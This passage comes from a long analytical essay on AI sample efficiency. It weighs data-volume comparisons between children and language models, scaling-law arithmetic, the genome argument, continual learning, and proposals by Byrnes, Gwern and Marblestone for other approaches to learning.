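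This supports a weaker form of the small-data objection, in which networks can learn from a few examples but only in areas their training covered well. Each collapse was temporary, which suggests that the limit moves. The commenter may be right that predicting text rewards the ability to solve small problems, but if mvakde is right about purely pretrained models, prediction alone was not enough for ARC-AGI-2. That counts against the narrow version of the scaling hypothesis but not the broad one, because models that also had reinforcement learning and reasoned at length before answering have solved the benchmark.

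Skalse's objection in *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* concerns how networks generalize, not only which tasks they train on. Suppose a simple network, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, learns to copy binary numbers from odd examples only. The last digit is always 1, so the network never has to learn to copy it and fails on even numbers. A person would understand that the rule is to copy every digit. Skalse contrasts such networks with program induction, in which a computer searches for a short program that fits the examples. Program induction can find a rule for editing text from about five examples, and the rule then works on any text.

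Today's models can use this rival method by writing programs. One of Skalse's examples was that GPT-3 could play chess but couldn't solve a small maze described in words. In a separate test that let GPT-6 Astra run its own code, ARC Prize watched it learn a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It wrote one program to find routes, added others for fighting and for predicting the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. It succeeded with tools that people didn't have in their tests, so the result doesn't measure the model alone. Still, the objection that neural networks represent rules badly is weaker when they can write the rules as code.

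### When the context ends

In-context learning does not change a model's parameters. A model that learns a game today has to start again tomorrow unless someone gives it a record of what happened, whereas a person would still know the game. Keeping a fuller record can make a large difference even within a single game. At its low-effort setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% when only its notes carried over from one step to the next, and 98.0% when the test also preserved its hidden reasoning.

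But when a dataset is small, forgetting is easy to remedy. The trading fund's 240 monthly returns fit in a prompt, and a model can reread them every month. It can also save notes and programs to a file, as Astra did when it built small software libraries for particular games.

Notes are a poorer substitute for long experience. Twenty years in the job give a trader a record of past months, but they also change how she approaches a new one. In lsusr's terms, they improve her priors. For a model to improve in the same way, what it learns from one problem has to change its parameters. Continual learning is the attempt to do this without waiting for a developer to train the next model.

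Chan and colleagues compare a network's parameters to the neocortex, which learns slowly, and its context to the hippocampus, which holds recent memories. In the theory behind this comparison, the hippocampus replays its memories so that the neocortex can gradually absorb them. Deployed language models normally have no equivalent step.

Fine-tuning a model on its recent experience tends to damage what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a language model new facts and then tested it on general knowledge questions. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced its score on those questions by 89%. LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters, reduced it by 71%.

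The team then used a model with a large bank of memory slots and changed only the slots that the new facts activated unusually strongly. The model learned the new facts equally well, and its score on the old questions fell by only 11%. This method still uses gradient descent, so gradient descent doesn't have to cause as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning does. But recall of facts is easier to test than a trader's judgement, and an 11% loss would soon add up if it recurred with every new lesson.

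## How much more data models need than people

Step 5 of lsusr's argument is that brains solve the small-data problem. The usual evidence is that people read and hear far less than a language model is trained on. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. (Sixteen waking hours a day for eighteen years gives 210 million.) Patel estimates that the best models learn from tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times 200 million, and 200 trillion is a million times 200 million, so Patel's "close to a million fold" is the top of a wide range.

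This ratio compares how much data people and models receive, not how much they need. A large model can answer questions about more areas of law and chemistry, and in more languages, than any one person can, and much of its training data went into that breadth. The ratio therefore probably overstates how much more data a model needs to learn a skill that people also have. The human count also starts at birth, so it leaves out anything evolution contributed.

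Patel replies that models stay inefficient after pretraining. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but developers hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes. In reinforcement learning, a model may then attempt a single task hundreds or thousands of times. This is a good argument against the view that models need extra data only once, to catch up with people. But it shows how much data developers find worth buying, which may be more than the minimum a model needs. GPT-6 Astra also learned ARC Prize's unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the median successful person.

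### Counting the senses

Children also see, hear and touch things. Patel estimates that counting this sensory experience would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which lowers the ratio of model data to human data to between 50 and 20,000.

Knoche (2026), in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, measures information in bits and finds that a child receives more of it than a model does. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each fibre carries about 10 bits a second. Knoche adds 20% for the second eye, which sees mostly the same things, and multiplies by the 200 million seconds that a child is awake before the age of 12. The result is 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 15 times the 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits in a training set of 40 trillion tokens at 4 bits each.

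| What is counted | Person | Model | Model's data as a multiple of the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, to adulthood | 200 million words | 10 to 200 trillion tokens | 50,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Language and senses, to adulthood | 10 to 200 billion tokens | 10 to 200 trillion tokens | 50 to 20,000 |
| Vision against text, to age 12 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits | 1/15 |

The comparison in the last row is questionable because most of what an eye sends to the brain nearly repeats what it sent a moment earlier, and Knoche corrects for only part of this repetition. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, commenting on the post, adds that the comparison omits the images that the best models also learn from.

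Byrnes and Patel both note that blind people are as intelligent as anyone else. Byrnes roughly recalls that vision makes up perhaps 99% of sensory data, so most of that data can't be what makes people clever. The argument is weaker evidence against the importance of nonverbal experience in general. A blind child still handles objects, moves around and talks to people who answer, and a child may learn more from the few bits received by touching a hot stove than from an hour of looking at a wall. Counting bits doesn't capture these differences in how much people learn, so the language ratio is more informative, even though it leaves out experience that probably helps.

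### Driving and StarCraft

A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel also counts the teenager's previous 16 years of physical experience, and still finds that Waymo and Tesla needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

That can be checked roughly against Knoche's mileages of 200 million for Waymo's driverless cars and 10 billion for Tesla customers using its supervised driving software. At 30 miles an hour, that is 6.7 million and 330 million hours. A sixteen-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. Tesla's total is about 3,600 times the teenager's, in line with Patel's range, but Waymo's is only about 70 times. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, and each billion adds another 360 to its ratio.

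The number of miles driven is a poor measure of how many were needed for learning, because the cars could already drive during many of them. The standards also differ, since twenty hours of practice produces a novice, while Waymo needs a driver it can send out with nobody at the wheel. Knoche adds that the network has to fit in the car. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, while a brain has around 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. If driving follows a scaling law like the one for text, a network that small needs more data to perform as well as a larger one.

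Byrnes answers by imagining a known learning algorithm that gets the same amount of data as a person. It spends 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then has 30 hours of driving practice. Byrnes says it would not drive as well as a person, since otherwise somebody would have done this instead of what Waymo and Tesla do. Knoche partly disagrees, giving a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm could match human drivers after about two years of varied driving, on hardware with over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's. Even on this optimistic guess, the algorithm would use several hundred times as much driving practice as a teenager.

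Sceptics also cite AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. It outranked 99.8% of rated human players, according to DeepMind's paper *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Yarrow Bouchard states in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025) that this took 60,000 years of play against itself. For comparison, Bouchard assumes that a human professional played 16 hours a day from birth until turning professional at 35, which strongly favours the machine. That is 23 years of play, so Bouchard concludes that people learn the game "more than 2,500x faster".

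Bouchard gives no source for the 60,000 years. Knoche reconstructs the total from the paper's description of the training, in which twelve learning systems ran for 44 days. Each received about 25,000 new steps a second, and a step covered 0.369 seconds of the game:

$$12 \times 25{,}000 \times 0.369 \times 44 \times 86{,}400 \approx 4.2 \times 10^{11} \text{ seconds} \approx 13{,}300 \text{ years}$$

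That lowers Bouchard's ratio to about 580. If a person needs only one year of play to become competitive, it rises to 13,300.

It also matters whose experience one counts. The total is about 1,100 years for each of the twelve learners. bit-tech quotes DeepMind as saying that each agent in an earlier version, from January 2019, had experienced up to 200 years of play. The learners improved by playing one another, so counting only one agent's games understates how much play its training required. But a human professional also benefits from strategies that thousands of other players discovered, and Bouchard doesn't count their games. AlphaStar had some of this help too, because DeepMind (2019) first trained it to imitate human games, which Knoche puts at about 18 years of play.

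AlphaStar had no experience outside StarCraft. An experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, which Knoche describes, suggests how much such outside experience helps people. They disguised the objects in a simple platform game so that players could no longer recognise ladders, monsters or keys by sight. People's average time to finish rose from under two minutes to over twenty. On a smaller related game, removing most such cues had little effect on a reinforcement learner, because it had started without any knowledge of what objects like ladders do.

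Networks have since learned some games from very little play. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system, builds an internal model of a game and practises inside it. After about two hours of real play on each of 26 Atari games, its median score was 1.29 times the human baseline, with random play counted as zero. It beat the human score on 15 of the games but scored far below people on some that require long exploration, such as *Private Eye*, where it scored 100 and people scored roughly 70,000.

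Byrnes argues that the count should include the games a model simulates, since people don't replay millions of games in their heads. That's a fair objection when comparing brains with machines. It matters less for the small-data problem, because a trading fund that can accurately simulate a million crashes after seeing one is no longer short of crash data.

### Networks with a child's data

A more controlled approach is to train networks on the kind of language children hear, in similar amounts. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, used transcripts from cameras worn by children aged 6 to 36 months in 20 English-speaking families. They trained a separate set of networks on each family's transcripts, and others on transcripts mixed from several families and on all 2.8 million tokens together.

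One test asked the networks to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair, so guessing would score 50%. A standard network with 124 million parameters averaged 55% after training on data from a single family and 67% after training on data from all the families. On a test of everyday knowledge about the physical and social world, the same network scored 50% however many families' data it trained on.

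The second result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the recordings cover very little of any child's life. The family with the most data contributed 725,000 tokens. Frank estimates elsewhere that a young child hears about 561,000 words a month, so the network was trained on little more than a month of conversation, with no information about what people were looking at as they talked. When the team used up to 200 million tokens of invented dialogue instead, scores rose on all the tests, including the test of everyday knowledge.

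A follow-up suggests that networks at this scale do little more than count words. Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, trained 144 networks on samples of 100,000 words, each from one of 16 children's homes. Every child's networks predicted speech from that child's home better than speech from the others, mostly because other homes used words that the networks had never seen. A program that only counts sequences of up to five words showed nearly the same pattern. Neural networks predicted new speech better than this program only once the training text reached 400,000 to 1.6 million words, depending on the training setup.

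In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) tested models trained on 10 million to 100 million words. They looked at rules of English that some linguists think children can't learn from what they hear, because the sentences that would reveal the rules are so rare. For example, to turn "The man who did read the book will leave" into the question "Will the man who did read the book leave?", a speaker has to move "will" and not the first auxiliary verb, "did". Under another rule, called binding, "herself" in "The boy said the girl likes herself" refers to the girl.

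For the training sets of 10, 30 and 50 million words, the team made versions without any sentences that directly reveal these rules. Transformers trained on 10 million such words still did better than chance on all four kinds of rule in the study, with an average of 63.6%. At 100 million words, with nothing removed, the average was 74.7%. Children reach higher scores on less:

| Rule | Transformer, 10 million words | Transformer, 100 million words | Younger children | Older children |
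|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 52.8% | 73.1% | 57.5% (age 4 to 4½) | 89.4% (age 6 to 6½) |
| Forming questions | 55.7% | 51.9% | 38% (about 3 to 4½) | 80% (about 4½ to 6) |

A child who hears 561,000 words a month has heard about 40 million by age six. The transformer was trained on two and a half times as many, yet it did much worse than the children on binding and fell back to chance on questions. Yang and colleagues warn against comparing the percentages directly, because the children had to produce sentences or act them out, while the networks only had to assign a higher probability to the correct sentence in a pair. That difference probably helped the networks, so the percentages probably understate the children's lead.

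Networks trained on more text did better. GPT-2, which has the same design but learned from 40 gigabytes of text, scored 78.7% on questions and 77.5% on binding. GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on every type of sentence in the study. So networks can learn these rules, but they apparently need far more text than children do.

### Children speed up

Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, compares how the two kinds of learner improve. The data on children are checklists on which parents marked the words that their child could say. They cover 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, each with at least three checklists from different ages. Frank models the probability p that a child says a given word as

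$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{child's efficiency} + \kappa \log(\text{age}) - \text{word's difficulty}$$

Children hear words at a fairly steady rate, so age stands in for the amount of language they have heard. A κ of 1 means each word heard counts as much as any earlier one, and a higher κ means later experience counts for more. Estimates of κ for the five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. If a child has a 10% chance of saying a word at 18 months, the chance at 24 months would be 13% with a κ of 1 and 78% with a κ of 12. Frank writes that a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

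Frank then trained small GPT-2 networks on between 500,000 and 24 million words of speech from children's conversations. A three-year-old has heard roughly 24 million words. The networks' κ was about 1. As a scaling law predicts, each doubling of the text removed about 20% of the remaining reducible loss, however much the network had already read.

Experience may not be what makes children speed up. Their memory and speed of processing also improve as they grow, and nothing in a network's training corresponds to that. Parents report what a child says, so some of the acceleration may come from learning to talk rather than learning words. Frank acknowledges both problems, and that the study didn't test the causes experimentally.

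The training recipe may matter too, because weight decay helps when data is scarce and Frank didn't use it. But Kim and colleagues' better recipes hardly changed the exponent of the curve, so they would probably have improved Frank's networks without making their learning accelerate.

The more serious limitation is scale. In-context learning usually appears only after much more training than these networks had. Hernandez and colleagues also found a form of acceleration in large networks: one that has learned English needs far less Python code than one starting from nothing. The safest reading of Frank's result is that children begin learning how to learn within their first few tens of millions of words, and that ordinary networks don't.

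### Would a larger network need less?

If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, which is very uncertain, brains are larger than today's models. Patel guesses that a brain has 100 trillion synapses and that today's models have about 5 trillion parameters. Larger networks need less data to reach the same loss, so people may need less data simply because their networks are bigger.

The scaling law gives an estimate of how much this could explain. Call the penalty for limited size P and the penalty for limited data Q, so that the loss is E + P + Q. An infinitely large network has no size penalty. It can therefore let its data penalty rise to P + Q and still reach the same loss. Because Q shrinks as the amount of data to the power b, the network needs less data by a factor of

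$$\left(1 + \frac{P}{Q}\right)^{1/b}$$

A compute-optimal model has the lowest loss possible for its compute, so a 1% increase in its size must lower the loss by as much as a 1% increase in its data. The increase in size lowers the loss by a% of P and the increase in data lowers it by b% of Q, so P/Q equals b/a. Hoffmann and colleagues originally published a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, which give a ratio of 0.82 and a saving of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel does the same calculation and reports a "factor of ~10".

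Many models are not compute-optimal, because developers often train a smaller network on more text to make it cheaper to run. Suppose a model uses the same compute as a compute-optimal one but has a tenth of the parameters and ten times the data, and so 100 times as many tokens per parameter. Its size penalty is larger and its data penalty smaller, which raises P/Q to 3.4. An infinitely large network could match it with about 1/200 of the data.

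| Starting model | Larger network | Data saving, original constants | Data saving, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal | 20 times as large | 4.5-fold | 4.1-fold |
| Compute-optimal | Infinite | 8.5-fold | 7.1-fold |
| 100 times more tokens per parameter | Infinite | 204-fold | 163-fold |

The 200-fold figure weakens Patel's argument, since some of the gap then comes from the choice to build small models. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, for instance, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter, which is 94 times Chinchilla's 20. Patel's smaller saving may still be right for the largest models. If they have 5 trillion parameters and were trained on 100 trillion tokens, their ratio is 20 tokens per parameter, the same as Chinchilla's.

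Neither reduction closes the language gap, which is a factor of 50,000 to 1,000,000. Dividing it by 8.5 leaves a factor of about 6,000 to 120,000, and dividing it by 200 leaves 250 to 5,000. Size could account for the whole gap only if we also count what people take in through their senses and use the lowest estimates.

All these savings come from extrapolating a fitted formula far beyond its data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to networks with up to about 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. With the corrected constants, it predicts that an infinitely large network trained on a person's 200 million words would have a loss of 3.73, far above Chinchilla's 1.97, but no run used to fit the formula had so little text. The formula also describes a single network trained in the usual way, and ensembles can do better.

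A different training recipe might change the curve. Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, proposes that brains learn efficiently because they are enormously oversized for their data, and that artificial networks could do the same. The recipe is to train an extremely large network on a small, carefully filtered dataset, using very large steps of gradient descent. Gwern expects such a network to perform poorly until late in training and memorise little, then generalise much as people do. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, making networks larger could reduce the data they need by much more than the formula allows, with gradient descent still the learning algorithm.

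## Whether the brain shows that another algorithm is needed

If Gwern is right, people can learn from little data because their brains are very large, rather than because they use an unknown learning algorithm. A 2021 post by lsusr argues for a different algorithm, on the grounds that the human genome is too small for inherited priors to matter much.

### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so takes 2 bits to record, which makes 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. lsusr uses one gigabyte as an upper bound and adds that most DNA has nothing to do with priors about the world. (The egg cell also passes on some information outside the DNA, but even a tenfold allowance for that would leave the total under ten gigabytes.)

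The post then says the genome is about a hundred times larger than GPT-3's parameter count and training data, which is backwards. At two bytes each, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes and its 300 billion training tokens take up about 600, so the one-gigabyte genome is hundreds of times smaller. This looks like a slip, because lsusr concludes that we have enough data and compute to overwhelm our evolved priors, which makes sense only if the genome is smaller.

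For an ideal learner, the corrected conclusion holds. Suppose a Bayesian knows nothing about human evolution and starts by considering every possible genome of this length. It gives each one a probability of 1 in 2 to the power of 6 billion, and averages the predictions of the brains that those genomes would build. Whatever probability the real human genome's brain gives to some body of data, the average must give at least that tiny fraction of it. In terms of loss,

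$$\text{total loss without the genome} \le \text{total loss with the genome} + 6 \times 10^9 \text{ bits}$$

Spread over GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, the handicap is at most 0.02 bits per token.

No computer could run this learner, and a practical one may do far worse, because a short piece of information can be very hard to find. For example, a 256-bit encryption key fits in 32 bytes, and a modest amount of encrypted text is in principle enough to identify it, but gradient descent would not find it.

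The bound also doesn't support step 6, which says that inherited priors are too small to explain how people learn from so little. That depends on how the genome compares with a person's data, not GPT-3's. The genome's 6 billion bits come to 30 bits for each of the 200 million words that a person takes in by adulthood. If only a tenth of the genome affected learning, that would still be 3 bits per word, and Chinchilla's entire loss is 2.8 bits per token. So the genome has room for priors that would give a child an enormous advantage, though this doesn't show that it contains them.

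### Rules instead of stored knowledge

People still make the genome argument. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a web page critical of the claims made for language models, compares the genome, at about 700 megabytes, with the roughly 12 gigabytes of memory that even a small model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, needs. It adds that genes don't vary with the language a child will speak, and concludes that people probably inherit an ability to learn rather than stored linguistic information.

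That is a reasonable inference, but it doesn't show that a different algorithm is needed. An ability to learn can consist largely of priors, and a strong prior can have a very short description. For example, suppose a network layer turns one 32-by-32 image into another. If every output pixel can depend on every input pixel in its own way, the layer has 1,024 × 1,024 parameters, just over a million. If a rule makes each output pixel depend only on the 3-by-3 patch around it, in the same way everywhere, the layer has nine. The rule fits in one sentence and contains no facts about any image, yet it greatly reduces the number of images the network needs, because what it learns in one corner applies in all the others.

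A genome could specify many rules of this sort, including rules for which brain regions connect, how synapses change with experience, what feels rewarding, and in what order abilities develop. A program of under a thousand lines can define and train a small language model. At 40 bytes a line, a tenth of the genome could hold nearly two million lines.

The genome also has to work this way because it is too small to list every connection in the brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so naming the target of one synapse takes about 36 bits. With Patel's guess of 100 trillion synapses, a complete wiring list would be about 600,000 times too long for the genome. *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Koulakov, Shuvaev and colleagues, 2022) starts from this mismatch. Animals are born with many abilities, so the rules that build their circuits must be compact enough to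 pass through what the paper calls a "genomic bottleneck".

The team imitated this with artificial networks. A small network, standing in for the genome, received labels for two neurons in a larger network and returned the strength of the connection between them. Although the small network had far fewer parameters than the large one, the large networks it generated could perform almost as well as fully trained ones before any training of their own. In the 2024 version of the paper, the researchers conclude that the bottleneck acts as a regulariser, favouring simple circuits that adapt easily to new tasks. If they are right, the genome's small size, which lsusr treats as a reason to discount inherited priors, would make those priors better.

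Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist on the team, goes further, claiming on a slide from one of his talks that "Animal learning is no better than machine learning" and that animals rely on innate structure instead. If he is right, step 7 of lsusr's argument is wrong, because there is no superior algorithm to find.

This fits some behaviour very well. Certain prey animals can walk within hours of birth, so they can hardly have learned to walk from data. But it doesn't fit the abilities that the small-data objection is mostly about. A preschooler can learn the word "ibex" from a few mentions at the zoo, and that word isn't in the genome. Evolution could have helped only by making children better at learning words in general.

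Gwern doubts that evolution supplied much knowledge, pointing out that human babies can't crawl for their first 5,000 hours and saying that the attempt to explain complicated social behaviour by a large number of inborn mental modules "has failed completely". This is a problem for the view that people inherit detailed knowledge, but much less so for the view that they inherit a good layout and good objectives, which needn't be visible in a newborn.

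### Loss functions as evolution's main discovery

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscientist who now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, suggests that evolution gave the brain much richer objectives than predicting the next token. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* summarises his position as "The brain's secret sauce is its reward functions, not its architecture."

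It is unclear how genes could reward anything abstract. A child's concept of being respected forms during life, in neurons that no gene could have identified in advance. One possible solution combines a crude inborn detector with learning. Suppose a simple circuit makes an infant flinch at small, dark, scuttling shapes, and another part of the brain learns to predict the flinch. Once the child understands speech, that second part will also react to the sentence "there's a spider on your back", because the sentence predicts a flinch too. The genome has to specify only the detector and the instruction to predict the flinch.

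Inborn preferences can also affect which training data the brain gets. Babies only minutes old prefer to look at blobs arranged like a face, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a Transformer article on alternatives to language models. An infant with that preference gets a lot of experience of people without needing to inherit facts about them.

lsusr files such instincts separately. In the 2021 post, most human priors concern things like attractive partners, tasty food and snakes, while reasoning runs on a few simple algorithms. If Marblestone is right, the two aren't separable, because the instincts determine what the reasoning system learns and when. He also told Transformer that people may not be better at learning in general, only "better at learning the things that are relevant in the human world". Dubey's experiment with the disguised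 platform game supports this a little, since people lost much of their advantage when familiar objects no longer looked familiar. (Those cues could have been learned rather than inborn.)

Nobody has built a brain-like set of objectives and shown that it makes a network much more data-efficient. Until someone does, Marblestone's view is only a plausible hypothesis, but that is enough to defeat lsusr's elimination argument, which works only if inherited priors are unimportant.

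### What "a different algorithm" could mean

lsusr writes in one place that brains may run something other than gradient descent, and in another that they run something better than the multilayer perceptron. A multilayer perceptron is an architecture, the simple kind in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, and gradient descent also trains many others. An argument against one is not an argument against the other, and it matters for the scaling hypothesis which of them the brain improves on.

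| What the brain does better | Who suggests it | If this is essential, the narrow version is | If this is essential, the broad version is |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learns by a rule other than gradient descent | lsusr | False | False |
| It has better objectives or a better architecture, which gradient descent could also train | Marblestone | False | Unharmed |
| It uses much the same method with a larger network, less data and bigger steps | Gwern | False as stated, though only the settings change | Supported |

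If the brain used an unfamiliar learning rule, that would show that the rule works, but not that it is essential, because gradient descent might still be able to reach the same abilities less efficiently.

The case that the brain uses a better learning rule is also weak. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed the first biologically plausible rule in 1949, and researchers have proposed many since. According to Gwern, all of them do worse than backpropagation, or at best about as well. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute the changes that gradient descent makes. The brain's rule may still be undiscovered, or backpropagation may already be as good or better. Brains and AI systems seem to share at least one learning method. Transformer notes that the dopamine system uses temporal difference learning, which Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto described mathematically in the 1980s, before anyone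 knew that brains used it. Temporal difference learning updates a prediction of future reward whenever a later prediction disagrees with it, and programmers routinely combine it with gradient descent.

### Byrnes's simple core

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI at the Astera Institute, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that is still undiscovered and that language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. With this same unmodified design, humans invented farming, science and rockets, which evolution could not have prepared them for.

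That last point is a good answer to Zador, because innate structure can't contain rocketry, so people must be able to learn things far from anything their ancestors did. This ability is also why Byrnes expects the missing algorithm to be so powerful. He guesses that it could reach human level from a random start on roughly one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. He thinks that once it did anything impressive, superintelligence might be 0 to 30 person-years of research away.

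Byrnes argues that simple ideas can go undiscovered for a long time, in reply to the objection that with so much money at stake, someone would have found the algorithm already. His examples are wheels on suitcases and the Riemann hypothesis, which had a million-dollar prize and no proof when he wrote. He adds that a proof can be very hard to find even if it looks simple afterwards.

His argument from the genome is weaker than his argument from rockets. He says the brain's algorithm must be simple enough to fit in our small genome, but two million lines of code is not simple by the standards of machine learning. The small genetic differences between people and chimpanzees are also inconclusive. Byrnes takes them as evidence that the core is simple and was already mostly in place. Gwern cites research describing the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. If that is right, our advantage over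 other primates is an example of scaling.

Byrnes also objects to imitation. He argues that language models get most of their power from copying human text, while brains work things out. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language created one, and a network trained on text without any grammar would not. This is a real difference, though an inborn readiness for grammar would explain it as well as a better algorithm would. Byrnes's preferred model for brain-like learning is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go without human games, and it learned by gradient descent. So if imitation is the problem, the solution may be a different training objective, which the broad version of the scaling hypothesis allows.

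In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, from February 2026, Byrnes withdrew his earlier statement that language models would plateau. He said they could keep improving in some respects without ever matching a brain in others, as chess engines do. He also said he would probably have been surprised by how capable they had become.

### The linear algebra experiment

The March 2026 post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* led Byrnes to make a testable prediction. The test would be to train a language model on data with every trace of linear algebra removed, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, while a person with the same books would succeed after some weeks or months.

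His reasoning depends on the transformer's design, in which each token passes through a fixed number of layers and later layers can't send results back to earlier ones. Linear algebra is a chain of concepts in which eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices. Byrnes thinks the chain is too long to work through in one pass. The model can write notes, but its parameters stay the same, so on each new pass it has to understand both the notes and the textbook from scratch. A student's brain, by contrast, changes as she reads, and after a few weeks she can easily understand sentences that used to be gibberish.

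A commenter replied that written notes do carry results from the last layer back to the first. A model that had grasped what a matrix is could write an explanation suited to itself, which its early layers could then absorb quickly. Reinforcement learning might teach it to write such notes. Byrnes answered that the notes would only be more textbook material, and that no textbook could make eigenvectors intelligible in a single pass. Another participant was largely convinced by Byrnes but asked whether it would help to let the first layer read the last layer's output from the previous token, which would be a small change to the architecture.

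Nobody has run the experiment. A success would remove one of the best remaining reasons to think that in-context learning has a low ceiling. If the experiment failed, that would weaken the idea that a fixed network can learn anything from its prompt, but it wouldn't be evidence against gradient descent. Byrnes excludes from his argument systems that gather new data and keep running gradient descent on it, because their learning comes from the training program rather than from the model's imitation of learners. He doubts that such systems would work for long. In the comments on the February interview, he predicts that a model fine-tuned on its own conclusions would lock in its mistakes and get worse. A commenter there thought this less likely if the model checked its work against experiments and with human reviewers before training on it.

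### Gwern's proposal

Gwern wants to keep gradient descent but change nearly everything about how developers use it. The full proposal is to train a network with more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, on only about 100 million words. The text should be as varied as possible, with duplicates removed, so that memorising any of it helps little. Gradient descent's step size should rise and fall in cycles.

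The idea comes from grokking. A small network trained on arithmetic first memorises its examples and fails on new ones. After much more training, it sometimes gets the new ones right because it has found a general method. Gwern suspects that ordinary language models settle into the nearest solution that works, which is a mass of memorised facts and shortcuts. Large training steps would throw the network out of such solutions ("catapulting"), and an enormous number of parameters would give it smooth routes to better ones. Small steps would then let it settle into one of these.

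Gwern thinks brains do something similar, which would explain several oddities. People forget most of their childhood and can't memorise a page without effort. Children develop in spurts and go through stages of making strange mistakes. Savants with extraordinary memories often have trouble with abstraction. These facts fit the theory, but Gwern chose them with it in mind, and each has other possible explanations.

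One pass over 100 million words (about 130 million tokens) with 100 trillion parameters would take only about an eighth of the compute DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. Memory would be a bigger obstacle. At two bytes each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of about 2,500 H100 chips. Finding the right settings could also take many failed runs.

Gwern therefore suggests that researchers start by training small networks on arithmetic with many different recipes and testing them only on the hardest 0.1% of problems. A successful recipe would have a steeper scaling curve on those problems, even if its average score was worse at first. The test is sensible because it measures the scaling exponent, which the methods of Kim and colleagues failed to improve. Gwern reports no results and rates the proposal "unlikely" to be right. The Slowrun contest offers slight encouragement, since large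 networks, heavy regularisation and cycles of large and small steps all helped there, but its networks had thousands of times fewer parameters than Gwern has in mind.

### Who is paying for alternatives

Investors have put more than $3.3 billion into five companies that the publication Transformer describes as looking beyond scaled-up language models. Three of them build world models, which predict how an environment will change, usually in response to an action. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants such models to predict compressed descriptions of a scene instead of every pixel or word. David Silver, a former DeepMind researcher who led the AlphaZero work, wants systems that learn entirely from their own experience. Yuan Cao, also formerly at DeepMind, combines language models with explicit symbolic reasoning.

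| Company | Approach | Money raised | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | World models that predict abstract states | Over $1 billion | None of its own; a robot using Meta's earlier V-JEPA 2 moved objects it had never seen |
| World Labs (Fei-Fei Li) | World models | $1 billion | Interactive video that looks right but doesn't obey physics reliably |
| Odyssey | World models | $310 million | Models its chief executive calls "sort of GPT-2 equivalents" |
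| Ineffable Intelligence (Silver) | Reinforcement learning without human data | Over $1 billion | No product |
| Unreasonable Labs (Cao) | Language models with symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million | A design for a light, strong, flexible sheet |

The sheet had a layered structure like a butterfly's wing. Two journalists at Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and thought its answer looked similar, so the sheet's design is poor evidence that the symbolic part was needed.

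A better argument for world models comes from transformers trained to give driving directions for New York City. Their directions were nearly perfect, but researchers found that their internal map contained impossible routes. In the Othello experiment, by contrast, a network did represent the board. Good next-word prediction evidently doesn't guarantee an accurate model of the world.

The funding shows that serious researchers doubt the narrow version of the scaling hypothesis. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has said there is a roughly 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing. But LeCun's and Silver's approaches still train neural networks, which is usually done by gradient descent, so their success would fit the broad version.

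Most of these companies aren't relying on small data either. World models need far more video than anyone has collected, and some startups pay people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry. AlphaZero needed no human games because it could play millions against itself, but this works only where a system can easily get that much practice, which it can't in low-frequency trading.

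## Rare events as a test: storms, driving and forecasting

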